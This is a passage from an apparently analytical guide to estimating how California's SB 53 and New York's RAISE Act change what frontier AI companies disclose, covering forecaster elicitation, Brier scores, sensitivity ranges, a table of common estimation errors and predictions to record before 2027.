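One way to get the starting probabilities is to ask several people who know the industry. The question should specify a company, an item, a date and how the law came to be absent. For example: "Suppose California's governor had vetoed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and all other laws had stayed the same. What is the probability that Meta would have a safety framework on its website on 1 January 2029?" Each person then answers the same question for the actual world, and the difference between the two answers is their estimate of the law's effect.

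A question such as "If SB 53 is repealed in 2027, will Meta keep its framework?" is less useful because forecasters will consider why a repeal might happen. If they expect Congress to replace the state laws with a federal disclosure duty, they will give a high probability, and the analyst will underestimate SB 53's effect. If they expect a repeal only when politicians have lost interest in AI safety, they will give a low probability, and the analyst will overestimate the effect.

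Forecasters should answer separately, before they see each other's numbers or the analyst's. Suppose five of them give 40%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%. The median is 80% and the mean is 74%, and the mean is lower almost entirely because of the 40% forecast. The analyst should ask that forecaster for their reasons before choosing between the two, because they may know of a plan to withdraw the document. The analyst should also publish all five answers, because the range shows how much the forecasters disagree.

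Nobody will ever find out what would have happened after a veto, so these answers can't be scored. The analyst can instead test the same people on related questions that will have an answer, such as whether OpenAI will disclose the computing power used to train its next major model, which no state law requires. The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Forecasts can be scored by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. People who score well on 20 or 30 questions about next year's disclosures deserve more weight on the hypothetical questions about what companies would have disclosed without legal requirements. Their skill may not carry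 over fully, but their scores are better evidence of how well they will judge the hypothetical questions than their job titles are.

### Reporting a range and testing the assumptions

The final result should be a range for each item and comparison world. The table uses the assumed numbers above. For frameworks, the ranges come from halving and doubling the chance that each company would not have published without the mandates. For training data, they come from halving and doubling the chance that each company would have published without them. For January 2029, the withdrawal rate also varies from 2% to 25% around a central value of 10%. For incidents, N varies from 0 to 5.

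| Item | Without SB 53, other laws remain | Without any disclosure mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Public framework, January 2026 | 4 points (2 to 7) | 7 points (4 to 15) |
| Public framework, January 2029 | About 0 | 33 points (9 to 64) |
| Training data summary, late 2026 | 0 | 93 points (86 to 96) |
| Incidents in 2026 known to officials | 0.8 (0 to 2) | 1.4 (0 to 3.5) |

Only the left column is the effect of SB 53 alone. The right column is the effect of all the disclosure laws together.

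For January 2026, the example assumes that the EU rules halve the chance that a company would have no public framework, but don't eliminate it, because the EU Code does not require signatories to publish the full text. By 2029, SB 53's separate effect on frameworks is about zero, because New York's law will require the same companies to publish them. The retention effect therefore comes from the state laws as a group. Federal preemption would remove all the state laws but leave the EU rules, so its effect would lie between the two columns.

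A world with no prospect of legislation needs a separate estimate. Three of the five companies had published a framework by August 2024. If the same share, 60%, would have published one in that world, the effect in January 2026 would be 40 percentage points, though this estimate depends almost entirely on judgment.

These ranges are not 95% confidence intervals. They show how far the answer moves when the inputs vary within limits that the analyst chose. Varying one input at a time, a method called sensitivity analysis, shows which of them matters most. For frameworks in January 2029, without any mandate:

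| Assumption | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Annual withdrawal rate | 2% to 25% | 13 to 61 points |
| Chance of having no framework in January 2026 | Half to double the assumed values | 30 to 38 points |
| Companies that resume publishing after withdrawing | 0% to 20% a year | 33 to 24 points |
| Withdrawals that happen despite the law | 0% to 2% a year | 33 to 27 points |

Varying the withdrawal rate changes the result by 48 points, far more than varying any other input. Better data on what companies withdraw could therefore change the estimate a great deal, while more research on why they first published their frameworks would barely affect it. It also helps to calculate the value at which a conclusion changes. In this example, the laws preserve at least one framework out of seven by 2029 if the withdrawal rate is above about 2.5% a year.

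### Checking someone else's estimate

An estimate can't be checked unless it states the comparison world, the dates and the list of items, so a reader should look for these first. The table lists common errors and whether each usually raises or lowers the estimated effect.

| Error | Usual direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treating everything published after the law as its effect | Too high | Companies would have published some of it anyway |
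| Using the compliance rate as the effect | Too high | Voluntary disclosures also count as compliance |
| Crediting one law with items that another requires | Too high | The other law would still have produced them |
| Counting text moved from an older document as new | Too high | The public could already read it |
| Counting a vague document as full disclosure | Too high | The law may have added a page but few facts |
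| Starting the record in an unusually bad period | Too high | Disclosure would probably have recovered |
| Dropping companies or models that avoided the law | Too high | Only those that disclose remain in the data |
| Reading documents more generously after the law | Too high | The coding changed and the disclosure did not |
| Starting the "before" period after companies began to prepare | Too low | The baseline already includes part of the effect |
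| Assuming that companies would have kept publishing | Too low | This removes the retention effect |
| Comparing with companies that copied the covered ones | Too low | The comparison group also responded to the law |
| Evaluating overlapping laws only one at a time | Too low for the laws together | Each seems unnecessary while the others remain |
| Counting only public documents | Too low | Confidential reports are missing |
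| Counting the same fact twice | Either | The estimate moves too far and looks too certain |

An estimate can contain errors in both directions, and counting them does not show whether it is too high or too low overall. If a study ignores three weeks of early preparation and also credits SB 53 with every training data summary, its estimate will be far too high. When the data are available, the best response is to correct one error at a time and see how much the estimate changes.

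### Predictions to record before New York's law takes effect

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so analysts still have a few weeks to record their predictions. They should name the companies and archive their current documents, storing a hash of each file as Zhu did. They should also specify which version of each law they mean, because SB 53 may change. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, and Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the July breach. California's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of the companies and models covered.

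Most of New York's public duties repeat California's, so the New York law's effect will show in the requirements that differ, not in the existence of frameworks. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points to New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California, and to the state's broad power to write further rules. New York also requires companies to file disclosure statements and can fine them up to $3 million for repeated violations.

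The two laws also have a smaller difference in wording. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how a company "approaches" ten topics. The bill text from the New York State Senate lists the same topics but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. If New York's wording matters, we would expect companies to add specifics to documents that already satisfied California.

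Two predictions could test whether the New York law changes what companies publish.

| Prediction | Probability if the law matters | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI publish a new or revised framework from 18 to 31 December 2026 | 60% (assumed) | 29% |
| By 30 June 2027, at least four of the seven companies add a number, a named test or a named decision-maker to two or more of the ten topics | 50% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |

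The 29% comes from 2026, when two or more of these five companies published before two of the seven placebo dates tested. The odds that the law matters roughly double if the December prediction comes true and fall by a little under half if it fails. A failure would be weak evidence that the law doesn't matter, because companies may have prepared one document for both states.

Other predictions can test the inputs to the SB 53 estimate:

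- **Which companies the laws cover.** New York must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is open and that companies must register by 1 January. An assumed 60% chance that all seven companies appear by 31 March 2027 would be a reasonable starting forecast. If only five appear, each company counts for 20 points instead of 14.
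- **How many incidents are reportable.** California's first yearly summary of incidents is due in 2027, and New York's in 2028. The example above assumes two reportable incidents in 2026. A summary that covers none would reduce the estimated effect for that year to zero, unless companies failed to report some.
- **Whether New York's deadline speeds up reports to California.** A company that has to write a report for New York within 72 hours can send it to California the same day. California's reporting form asks for the date of the incident, so its officials could compare the typical delay before and after 1 January 2027. Outsiders could not.
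- **How often companies withdraw disclosures.** For each of the seven companies, choose ten items that it publishes now and that no law requires, which makes 70 in total. By the end of 2027, a 2% withdrawal rate would remove one or two of them, a 10% rate about seven, and a 25% rate about 17 or 18.

The count of withdrawals matters most, because the estimate for 2029 depends more on the withdrawal rate than on any other input. The count has one known bias. If companies move staff from optional disclosures to required ones, they will drop optional items faster than they would have without the laws, and the estimated rate will be too high.
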